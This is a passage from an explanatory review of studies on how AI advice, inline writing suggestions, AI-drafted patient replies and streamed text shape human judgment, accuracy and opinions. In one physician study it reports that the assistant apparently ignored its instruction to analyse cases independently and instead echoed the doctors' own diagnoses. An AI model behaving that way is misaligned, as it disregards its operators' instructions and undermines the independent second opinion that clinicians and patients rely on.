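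People also have a threshold for answering a question at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six hard questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. One question asked what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The answer is a blue Toyota Aygo, but one of the AI's replies named a Fiat 500.

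The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. Other models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the questions right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often assistants give it.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

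The other three experiments added money. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first of these experiments, participants read the payment rule once at the start. In the next, a reminder accompanied every question. The last kept the reminders but displayed the AI answer automatically:

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
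|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, with reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, with reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, with reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, with reminders | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people more careful with the AI. In the version with reminders, when money was at stake, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were correct. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the three experiments showed this clearly.

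Following the AI's advice cost participants money. In the last experiment, paid participants without AI got 27% of the questions right and 34% wrong, so they lost a little under 1 cent per question. Those who saw the AI answers got 14% right and 79% wrong, and lost about 6.5 cents per question.

In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 30 out of 100 on average without AI and 76 with it.

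Showing the answer automatically made little difference compared with letting people ask for it. Without payment, people declined 1% of the time when the answer appeared automatically and 2% when they had to request it. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. People who could choose requested the answer to most of the questions, so they usually saw it too, which would explain the small difference.

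The experiments show that people often fail to spot wrong advice on subjects they know little about, and that they say "I don't know" less often when they have an answer to hand. The researchers argue that this drop can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who expects an assistant to be right more than half the time should give its answer, even with 10 cents at stake.

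The share of correct answers fell from about 28% to 9% across the unpaid conditions. This is better evidence of harm, because some people must have given up correct answers they would have reached on their own.

The researchers also counted blank boxes and random typing as declining. A bored participant without AI might leave a box empty, while one with AI can copy the answer on the screen. This may explain some of the gap, but the effect should be smaller when participants are paid to be accurate, and the gap was just as large when they were.

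### Four versions of the same assistant

The wrong answers in the film experiments gave people little chance to benefit. The AI had more room to help in a test of familiar reasoning errors by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's nudge unit. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), BIT gave people in Britain and the United States a series of problems and analysed the answers of 3,793 of them. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

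One group had no AI. The second could click to chat with an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third, called Shown LLM, had the same assistant. BIT writes in its summary that this group saw AI advice by default, but in its description of the method it writes that they had to send the assistant at least one message before they could answer. The fourth group also had to send a message, but their assistant asked questions to make them reflect and was instructed not to give answers.

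Each problem came in two versions that differed in something that arguably shouldn't affect the answer, or should affect it less than it usually does:

- For the *decoy effect*, people chose between a cheap magazine subscription and an expensive one. Half also saw a third option that was clearly worse than the expensive one but cost the same.
- For *sunk costs*, they chose between a hotel room that they had already booked for a meeting and a better room that was free. They had already paid either $30 or $300 for the hotel, with no refund.
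- For *outcome bias*, they imagined taking the more reliable of two routes to an airport and arriving either on time or late, and then chose a route for the next trip.
- For *anchoring*, they said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the number.
- For the *trolley problem*, they said whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing someone in front of it.

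The table shows BIT's regression estimates of how far answers differed between the two versions of each problem. A smaller number means the irrelevant detail had less effect.

| Problem | No AI | AI on request | Shown LLM | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Sunk costs | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
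| Anchoring (median estimate) | 24,000 births | 10,000 births | 2,000 births | 20,000 births |
| Trolley problem | 71 points | 66 points | 67 points | 56 points |

The Shown LLM group did best on sunk costs, outcome bias and anchoring. The anchoring result, from a question about the number of births per day, is the easiest to explain because the AI could more or less supply the answer. The true figure is about 9,900. Without AI, the typical estimate was about 600 after people saw a low number and 24,000 after they saw a high one. In the Shown LLM group, it was around 9,000 to 10,000 after either. An early AI answer can therefore remove the influence of an earlier, worse number, but people then follow the AI's figure instead.

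The same group did worst on the decoy effect, and BIT's own trials of the assistant suggest why. When only two subscriptions were offered, the assistant tended to warn that the expensive one was there to influence buyers, which pushed people towards the cheap one. When the decoy was added, the assistant correctly identified it but then recommended the expensive subscription because it compared so well with the decoy, which is how decoys work.

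The reflective assistant had its clearest effect on the trolley problem, where people's answers to the two versions became more consistent. BIT suggests that the questions led people to notice what the two situations had in common. Consistency isn't necessarily an improvement, since many philosophers think that pushing someone to their death is worse than switching a track.

BIT then took the AI away and gave everyone new problems that tested for the decoy effect and the sunk cost fallacy. The size of each bias didn't differ significantly between the groups. Using the assistant for a few minutes had apparently not made people better or worse at avoiding these errors.

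Uneven dropout is a serious problem for all of these results. In the group without AI, 94% of the people who started finished, compared with 83% with AI on request, 70% in the Shown LLM group and 65% with the reflective assistant. Waiting for the AI's replies made the experiment longer, and the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, for example by being older on average and more likely to have a job. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink a lot or even reverse if the people who dropped out had answered in the way least favourable to its findings.

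The comparison between AI on request and Shown LLM comes closest to testing the effect of delivery, because both groups had the same assistant with the same instructions. But people who had to use the assistant were more likely to get its advice. The larger effects in that group may come from more people reading the advice rather than from the answer arriving early.

### When seeing the answer first helps

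Whether AI advice helps depends on how often it is right and on which advice people accept. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for this, which can be rearranged as:

accuracy with AI = h + (1 − h) × a × T − h × (1 − a) × M

Here h is how often the person would be right alone, and a is how often the AI is right. T is the share of correct advice the person takes when their own answer was wrong, and M is the share of wrong advice they take when their own answer was right. The middle term is what the person gains from the AI, and the last term is what they lose. The formula assumes that the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent.

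Suppose someone is right 60% of the time alone. A cautious version of this person has a T of 0.7 and an M of 0.4, while a readier one has a T of 0.9 and an M of 0.7. Both are about equally good at telling correct advice from wrong advice, with a d′ of roughly 0.8, and they differ only in how easily they accept it:

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious about advice | 78% correct | 41% correct |
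| Ready to take advice | 80% correct | 26% correct |

Accepting advice more readily helps slightly with the good AI but does serious harm with the bad one, which is roughly what happened with the film questions. *Beyond AI advice* likewise finds that accepting advice more readily helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and helps more as people get better at telling good advice from bad. So an interface that makes people readier to accept answers could help with one type of question and do harm with another, and users often can't tell in advance which type they are asking.

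*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which AI assistance isn't worth having when the AI's information overlaps heavily with what the person already knows, because the assistance adds little and people's mistakes in using it outweigh the gain.

In breast screening, a weaker first opinion can do harm even when people are suspicious of it. In some programmes, a second radiologist checks the first one's reading of each scan. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI and human first readers on scans from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. The AI's readings were 81% accurate and the humans' 85%, and the final decisions were also less accurate when the AI went first. This happened even though the odds that the second radiologist would overturn a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the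 AI. The final decisions were probably less accurate because the AI left the second radiologist more mistakes to catch.

A trial with doctors used a better AI and had better results. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 American physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. Others first worked through the case with ordinary resources, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

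Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, which matter most in practice, physicians who saw the AI first scored about 9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so anchoring on its answer would usually have moved physicians in the right direction. But in 8% of the cases where physicians had answered first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they consulted the AI.

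The order also affected what the AI wrote. Physicians who worked first pasted their own answers into the assistant along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of these cases, its diagnoses included all three of the physician's own 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it analysed the case without seeing a physician's answer. Asking physicians to judge first protects their independence, but the AI's second opinion may not be independent unless it finishes its analysis before it receives their answers.

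## AI suggestions and drafts inside the user's own writing

In the experiments described so far, people read or heard an AI's answer and then gave their own. Writing tools put the AI's words in the same text box as the user's, and whatever the user leaves there goes out under their name. The AI's text can be a short suggestion that the user accepts by pressing a key, or a complete draft that goes out as is unless the user edits it.

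When the writer stops typing, the program sends the unfinished text to a language model. A second or two later, an inline suggestion for how to continue appears in grey after the cursor. The writer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing, which makes it disappear.

Some AI assistants write a complete draft before the user has typed anything. When a patient messages a clinic, for example, software can pass the message and some details from the patient's record to a language model, which drafts a reply before the doctor opens the message. The doctor can rewrite the draft, change a few words or send it as it is.

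An AI draft is a default in the strict sense, but only for wording, which stays as written unless the user changes it. Inline suggestions enter the text only if the user accepts them, yet they can change writers' opinions, apparently even those of writers who never accept one.

### Essays written with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on whether AI writing suggestions change users' views. In it, 1,506 Americans wrote about whether social media is good for society. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant.

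Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this with two preregistered experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The abstract of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* summarises both experiments, and Dolan (2026) describes them in more detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour standardised testing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to hide the experiment's purpose. People who had used the assistant were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone.

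In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued with a sentence about why the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment.

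The researchers had asked these participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how much each person's views had changed. People with the assistant shifted towards its side, while the views of people without it didn't change.

The survey scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". Half a point is a quarter of the distance from "not sure" to "yes", which is a lot for one short essay. But the researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so the shift may have faded within days. They also made the assistants biased on purpose, and an ordinary assistant may lean less strongly, or in opposite directions for different users.

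In the first experiment, about 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that these people's opinions shifted too. This group selected itself, so comparing it with the people who wrote alone is less reliable than comparing the full groups. But people who disliked standardised testing had more reason to reject suggestions in its favour, so this group was probably less favourable to testing than average to begin with. That would make a shift towards testing harder to find.

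### Reading the arguments as a list

The first experiment tested whether people changed their minds simply because the suggestions contained arguments they hadn't considered. One group wrote without suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before starting. The assistant had a stronger effect than the list, which suggests that the arguments alone were not responsible.

This is good evidence that delivery matters, because both groups saw arguments for the same side from the same model. But the comparison isn't exact, because the assistant wrote each suggestion to continue what the person had just typed. Its suggestions were therefore similar but not identical to the list, and probably more relevant to the person's point.

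The timing also differed. People with the list read it once, before writing, and then had the whole essay to forget it or argue with it. People with the assistant kept seeing its arguments until they finished writing, shortly before the survey. Some of the difference between the groups may come from how recently and how often people saw the arguments, rather than from having them appear in their own writing.

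A closer test would record the suggestions one writer received and show them to another writer at the same points in their essay, but in a box beside the essay and with no key for accepting them.

### What writers do with suggestions

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens between an AI suggestion and the finished essay. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then immediately played each person a recording of their session and asked what they had been thinking at each point.

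Many of the writers said they interrupted their own train of thought to judge the assistant's suggestions. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." They usually accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, or if it didn't contradict what they had planned to say. One writer had planned to focus on the good side of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

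Another writer told the interviewer, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Suggestions are in fact opt-in, but several people talked as if the grey text were already in the essay and they had to opt out. One would "leave it in" after agreeing with it, and another wanted to "get rid of" the suggested text.

Participants also felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One said the assistant hadn't influenced them because they had rejected some of its suggestions. But a writer can reject every bad suggestion and still spend the whole essay on subjects the assistant raised. One participant who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments to its points, and so still wrote about the topics it had raised.

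Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The typical person with an assistant took 28 of their essay's 112 words from it, but finished only about 10% faster than the typical person without one, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per essay. Based on the pauses of people writing alone, suggestions would have been on their screens for only about 72 seconds.

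The researchers also sorted the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness and staying in touch with friends. The odds that a topic appeared in someone's essay were about four times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only the words people typed themselves.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already written. Someone who began with a sentence about phone addiction would get more suggestions about addiction, but would probably have written more about it anyway. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about global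 connections.

Haste explains part of the effect on what people wrote. Jakesch and colleagues had independent judges score each sentence of the essays from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). Among people who finished in under 160 seconds, the assistant moved the average score by 0.38. Among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences, it still moved the score by 0.20.

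### Why writing might change the writer's mind

Biased suggestions unsurprisingly lead to biased essays, but it is harder to explain why people also give different answers in a survey afterwards, when the assistant is gone. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to determine why, and listed three possible explanations.

One explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs. Someone who dislikes standardised testing but has written an essay in favour of it may reduce the discomfort by reporting a more favourable opinion. Another is *self-perception*, where people work out what they think partly from what they have done. A person with no firm view of fracking might conclude that they are against it because they have just written three paragraphs against it. The third is *biased scanning*, where the assistant's arguments are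 the ones that come to mind when people give their opinion in the survey.

All three predict a shift towards the assistant's side, but they differ on who should shift most and on what should stop it:

| Explanation | Who should shift most | What should reduce the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | People who wrote something they disagreed with and felt free not to | Requiring them to write for that side, so that the essay isn't their own choice |
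| Self-perception | People with no firm opinion beforehand | Reminding them of the opinion they gave weeks earlier |
| Biased scanning | People who read the most suggestions, even if they accepted none | Asking them to list arguments for the other side before the survey |

Dissonance seems the least likely of the three. The writers in *Reactive Writers* mostly accepted text they agreed with or at least didn't object to, which wouldn't cause much discomfort. Williams-Ceci also describes dissonance as a conscious adjustment, yet most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. They might have noticed the influence and not admitted it.

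The shift among people who accepted nothing fits biased scanning best, because reading the suggestions would be enough to cause it. It doesn't rule out self-perception, since people can reject a sentence and then make the same point in their own words. To separate the two, researchers could look at people who read the suggestions but didn't write essays favouring the assistant's side. If their opinions also shifted, they can't have inferred their new views from their essays.

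Biased scanning resembles query theory, the explanation given for the light-bulb experiments. In those experiments, the default had less effect when people first considered reasons for choosing the alternative. The same exercise might reduce the influence of a writing assistant's suggestions.

A follow-up survey a few weeks later would also help. An opinion that depends on which arguments are fresh in someone's memory should have faded by then, but someone who has concluded that they oppose fracking might still oppose it.

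Bhat and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, *self-persuasion*, in which people are more convinced by arguments they have developed themselves. Their interviewees often accepted a general sentence and then added an example from their own lives. One accepted a line about social media connecting people around the world, then explained why from personal experience. If self-persuasion is the cause, the biggest shifts in opinion should be among people who wrote a lot of their own text in support of the assistant's points, rather than among those who accepted the most suggestions.

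### Warnings that didn't work

Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were one-sided. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of people noticed an imbalance when the assistant agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would help. In their second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing and told others immediately after it. Neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, "We told people before, and after, to be careful."

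This would be odd if people treated the suggestions as advice, because they should discount advice from a biased assistant, much as the card-game players discounted defaults set by self-interested people.

But people can only discount a suggestion if they recognise it as biased. Someone who has read the warning may find a suggested sentence about the Eighth Amendment reasonable and decide that the warning doesn't apply to it. If the suggestion prompts a thought of their own, they may not connect that thought with the assistant. If biased scanning is the mechanism, a warning could make people trust the assistant less without bringing the missing arguments to mind.

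The warnings may also have been too general. Science News compares one with the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, from which a writer couldn't tell which side the assistant was on. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear next to the suggestions as people write. The warnings may still have helped slightly, because an experiment with 1,097 people divided among several groups could easily miss a small effect.

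Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he at least knows the original idea was his.

### Drafted replies to patients

The influence of an AI-drafted reply from a doctor is easier to judge than a shift in opinion about fracking, because the draft can be plainly wrong. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 American primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. The researchers had put significant errors in four of the drafts.

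Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four AI-drafted replies to patients: a misspelt medicine name, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise the signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians reviewing the drafts missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one physician corrected all four.

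These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without catching its errors. No more than nine physicians sent any one faulty draft untouched, so at least four must have changed something else in the message and left the error in. A hospital that used edits to judge whether its doctors were paying attention would have counted those four as careful.

The physicians liked the tool, and 90% said they trusted it. Most of the drafts were fine, so their trust wasn't unreasonable, but it may have made them less watchful for bad ones.

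It is less clear how many of the mistakes the drafts caused, because Biro and colleagues had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some doctors might have missed the blood clot without any AI. The patients were also fictitious, so a mistake couldn't hurt anyone. Physicians might have given the out-of-date vaccine advice because they didn't know the new guidance, which starting from a blank box wouldn't fix.

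Human review probably catches some kinds of error more easily than others. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Someone checking a note of their own consultation can also compare it with their memory, whereas a doctor opening a drafted reply may not yet have an answer of their own to compare it with. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed that the reply about the child had left out ketoacidosis.

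*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared replies that doctors wrote unaided with AI drafts they had edited. Six oncologists first replied to invented messages from cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were acceptable to send. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words, and still averaged 160 after editing.

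The advice changed along with the length. The doctors' own replies were more likely to tell patients to come in, while the drafts contained more general education and self-care advice. The edited replies were much closer in these respects to the drafts than to what the same doctors had written before. The doctors also agreed with each other more, going from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

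If the doctors had used the drafts only to save typing, the edited replies should have contained roughly the advice they had already given. Chen and colleagues suspect anchoring and automation bias, and worry that doctors were adopting the AI's assessment in place of their own. That may be right, but the two tasks weren't quite the same. A doctor told to make a draft acceptable has to remove what is wrong, but can leave in sensible advice on nausea that they wouldn't have bothered to write. Missing advice to come in urgently would be more serious. The doctors judged that 7% of the drafts risked severe harm if sent unedited, mostly because of mistakes about how urgent the problem was.

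Doctors in real clinics have relied on drafts much less, at least where the software made them choose whether to use one. At Stanford, clinicians saw the draft beside two buttons, one to start with the draft and one to start with a blank reply, so neither was the default. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them.

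*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Dutch hospital that offered clinicians the same choice but didn't let them send a draft directly. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but in more than half of those they replaced nearly all of it. As a result, only about a quarter of all replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording. Heavy editing may be necessary, since AI replies often differ from what clinicians would write, according to a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

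The drafts saved little time. Dutch clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took 153 seconds per message, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank reply. Those who used the draft spent less time writing but more time reading first. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, but notes that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it.

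These hospitals differed from the simulations in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the buttons reduced the drafts' influence on clinicians. The hospital clinicians had real patients, often knew them, and could ignore a poor draft, whereas Biro and Chen asked doctors to work on the drafts they were given. To measure the default effect, researchers would have to put the same draft in the message box for some clinicians and behind a button for others. A third group writing from scratch would show how many of the errors doctors would make anyway.

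## Response speed and text that appears word by word

An assistant can take half a second or half a minute to give the same answer. It can show the text all at once or stream it, a few words at a time, as the model generates it. Most chatbots stream their answers by default.

Language models produce text one piece at a time, and *AInimation* (2026) describes streaming, the word-by-word display, as a happy accident of that process. Streaming lets people start reading sooner. Although developers didn't design it to influence anyone, it also makes people read from the top, even when the part they need is at the end.

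The wait for the first word, the wait for the last word and the way the text appears in between can all change separately. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports timings for a chat tool for researchers. With streaming, the first characters typically appeared after 0.6 to 2 seconds, depending on the model and device. Without streaming, nothing appeared until the model had finished, which took 1.3 to 3.1 seconds. Complete replies took 12.5 to 16.1 seconds to appear, mostly because the tool reveals text at a fixed 50 characters per second, so the model had usually finished long before the user saw the last word.

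### What people might conclude from speed

People could take a fast answer as a sign of competence, as they might with a student who answers without hesitating. The designers of compar:IA, a French government website for comparing AI models, wrote that faster responses might seem more fluent or reliable, whatever their content.

People could take a slow answer as a sign of thought. In a 2004 experiment, Kruger and colleagues showed people two paintings by the same artist and told them that one had taken 18 hours and the other 4. People gave higher ratings to whichever painting they thought had taken 18 hours.

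It might also matter whether people can see the work. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) simulated travel and dating websites, some of which showed signs of effort while the user waited, such as a list of the airlines the site was searching. People sometimes preferred these sites to ones that gave identical results instantly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Worth the Wait?* that the display produced this effect, rather than the amount of work. People didn't value the service more when it searched more sites, and they tended to value it less as the wait increased from 10 to 60 seconds, with or without the display.

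A streamed answer could work like the list of airlines, except that the user watches the answer itself instead of an animation beside it.

Finally, waiting may just be annoying. These ideas make different predictions:

| If people mainly... | The same answer appears all at once | A streamed answer takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the words | No change | No change |
| Take speed as competence | Seems as good or better | Seems worse |
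| Take time as thought | Seems worse | Seems better |
| Give credit for work they can see | Seems worse | No change |
| Dislike waiting | Seems as good or better | Seems worse, or they stop asking |

### The same answer, streamed or all at once

Slow answers tend to be long answers to hard questions, so comparing their ratings with those of fast answers is a poor way to measure the effect of speed. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from compar:IA, a site where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can then vote for one or call it a tie.

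In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. If a model had recently answered exactly the same request, the software randomly showed the visitor either a new answer as the model wrote it or a *replay*, one of the model's stored answers to that request.

The programmers had meant replays to look like streaming. The software split the stored text into about fifteen pieces and paused after each one, but a fault ended the pause whenever the other model produced some text. As a result, the typical replay took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for a typical new answer to the same requests, which created an unplanned experiment on streaming.

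To measure the effect on votes, Chen and colleagues used a regression that amounts to:

left answer wins = β × (left is a replay − right is a replay) + adjustments

The left side of the equation is 1 if the visitor voted for the left answer and 0 if they voted for the right one. The bracket is 1 if only the left answer was a replay, −1 if only the right one was, and 0 if both or neither were. The adjustments account for the request, the two models, the week, and which of the answers could have been replays. β is the change in an answer's chance of winning when it is a replay.

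Across the 1,005 votes that picked a winner, the estimated effect of being a replay (β) was −25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4 and a 95% interval of roughly −34 to −17. An answer that would otherwise win half the time would win about 24% of the time as a replay.

The draw between replays and new answers seems to have been fair. For the same model and request, both went to similar visitors at similar times of day, and the replays were only about 1% longer.

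Even so, the stored answers might have been worse in some way that length doesn't capture. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at 265 texts that had received votes first as new answers and later, usually within hours, as replays. On average, the same text won 57% of its votes when visitors watched it appear gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Visitors weren't randomly assigned for this comparison, so the two groups could have differed slightly, but differences in wording can't explain the result.

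Voters could also attach reasons to their votes. This table shows how much more or less often they gave each reason for a replay than for a new answer, in percentage points:

| Reason | All replays | Same text in both forms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Displaying a text faster doesn't make it less complete or accurate. Some voters may have chosen a winner on a vague impression and then looked for a respectable reason, so the labels don't prove that they doubted any particular fact. But a developer who read these complaints would probably try to fix the model's writing, when the problem was how the site displayed it.

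### How far the result applies

The size of the penalty depends on how Chen and colleagues treat ties and conversations without a vote. Most conversations on the site ended without one. Among all the answers that could have been replays, being a replay lowered the share that won by 1.5 percentage points, from 11.2%, and raised the share that lost by 2.3 points, from 11.0%. Among the answers that did get a vote, the penalty is 15.9 points if a tie counts as half a win. The 25.8-point penalty applies only when people picked a winner.

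The requests were also unusual, because a replay was possible only when someone had typed the same request before. One request accounts for 19% of the answers in the analysis, and the ten most common account for 62%. Many requests were short questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Leaving out the request with the most votes barely changed the result, but people may behave differently when they ask their own questions about things that matter to them.

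A bigger limitation is that visitors usually saw a replay beside an answer that was still being written, and the contrast could make the replay look like a stock reply. Visitors could also give each answer a thumbs-up, so we can compare replays shown beside new answers with those shown beside other replays. When both answers were new, 5.6% got a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for replays beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower for replays beside another replay.

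The penalty shrank by about half when nothing on the screen was streaming. This smaller figure is probably the better guide for most people, who use a chatbot that gives one answer at a time. It is still not a close match, because the site's visitors had come to compare models.

The result matters most for rankings of AI models, which often rely on votes like these. A model whose answers happened to come from storage more often would drop in the ranking even if they were no worse.

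### Visible effort or easier reading

People might prefer streamed text because it looks like work, or because it is easier to follow than a block that lands all at once. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, collected evidence on both. They asked 297 people to imagine that they were writing a story or a business document, and to click a button for an AI to continue it. The continuations were fixed texts, which the researchers randomly paired with different ways of appearing. People rated quality on a scale from −2 to 2 and also rated how comfortable the text was to read:

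| How the text appeared | Words per minute | Quality | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Medium | 600 | 0.96 | 1.09 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Backwards | 600 | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| In random order | 600 | 0.61 | −0.31 |

The medium speed, somewhat faster than most people read, scored highest on both measures. This supports ease of reading over apparent effort as the explanation, since the slow version showed the AI "working" for longest but didn't get the highest rating for quality. Some participants did mention effort, though, including one who liked the slow version because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power".

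The difference in quality between medium and fast was only 0.14 points, whereas replays on compar:IA lost about half their wins. One reason may be that voters have to choose between the answers. Suppose voters' preferences between two equally good answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Making one answer seem 0.14 points worse would then cut its share of the votes from 50% to 24%. If the standard deviation were 0.8 points, the same change would cut its share only to 43%. When both models reply that the capital of France is Paris, a small difference in presentation could decide the vote because the voter has little else to judge by.

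This can't fully explain the gap, because the penalty didn't shrink for long answers, which give voters more to compare. The penalty was 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500, although the estimates by length are imprecise. Long answers are the hardest to take in when they appear all at once, which again fits the idea that streaming helps people read.

In a related experiment cited by Chen and colleagues, Jin and Gong found that people accepted AI answers more readily when the text appeared word by word than when it appeared line by line. People felt more absorbed in the word-by-word version, but the advantage was smaller when they needed to understand the content.

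Chen and colleagues suggest telling half of a group of readers that software sets the pace at which text appears, regardless of how much work the model did. This should reduce those readers' preference for streamed text if they are giving credit for effort, but make no difference if streaming simply makes the text easier to follow.

### When a streamed answer takes longer

Replays both removed the word-by-word display and shortened the wait. Chen and colleagues then studied 324,029 other compar:IA conversations in which both answers were new, to find out what extra waiting does when people can still watch the answer appear.

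They first estimated how long each model usually took to write an answer of a given length, then measured how much each answer's time differed from that estimate. They used only the part of the delay that came from congestion, which they estimated from how slowly the same model was answering other visitors that day. Congestion slows all answers regardless of the question, so this method avoids confusing the effect of a slow reply with the effect of a hard question.

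Slower answers didn't win more votes. Doubling the response time led to an estimated loss of about 2 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.4 to a gain of 1.4. Response time could still have had an effect, since some voters may have taken a delay as a sign of thought while others found it irritating. But any net benefit from looking thoughtful was small.

This result is also evidence against another possible explanation of the replay penalty, that people vote for whichever answer finishes last because it is fresh in their minds. If they did, slower answers should have won more often than faster ones.

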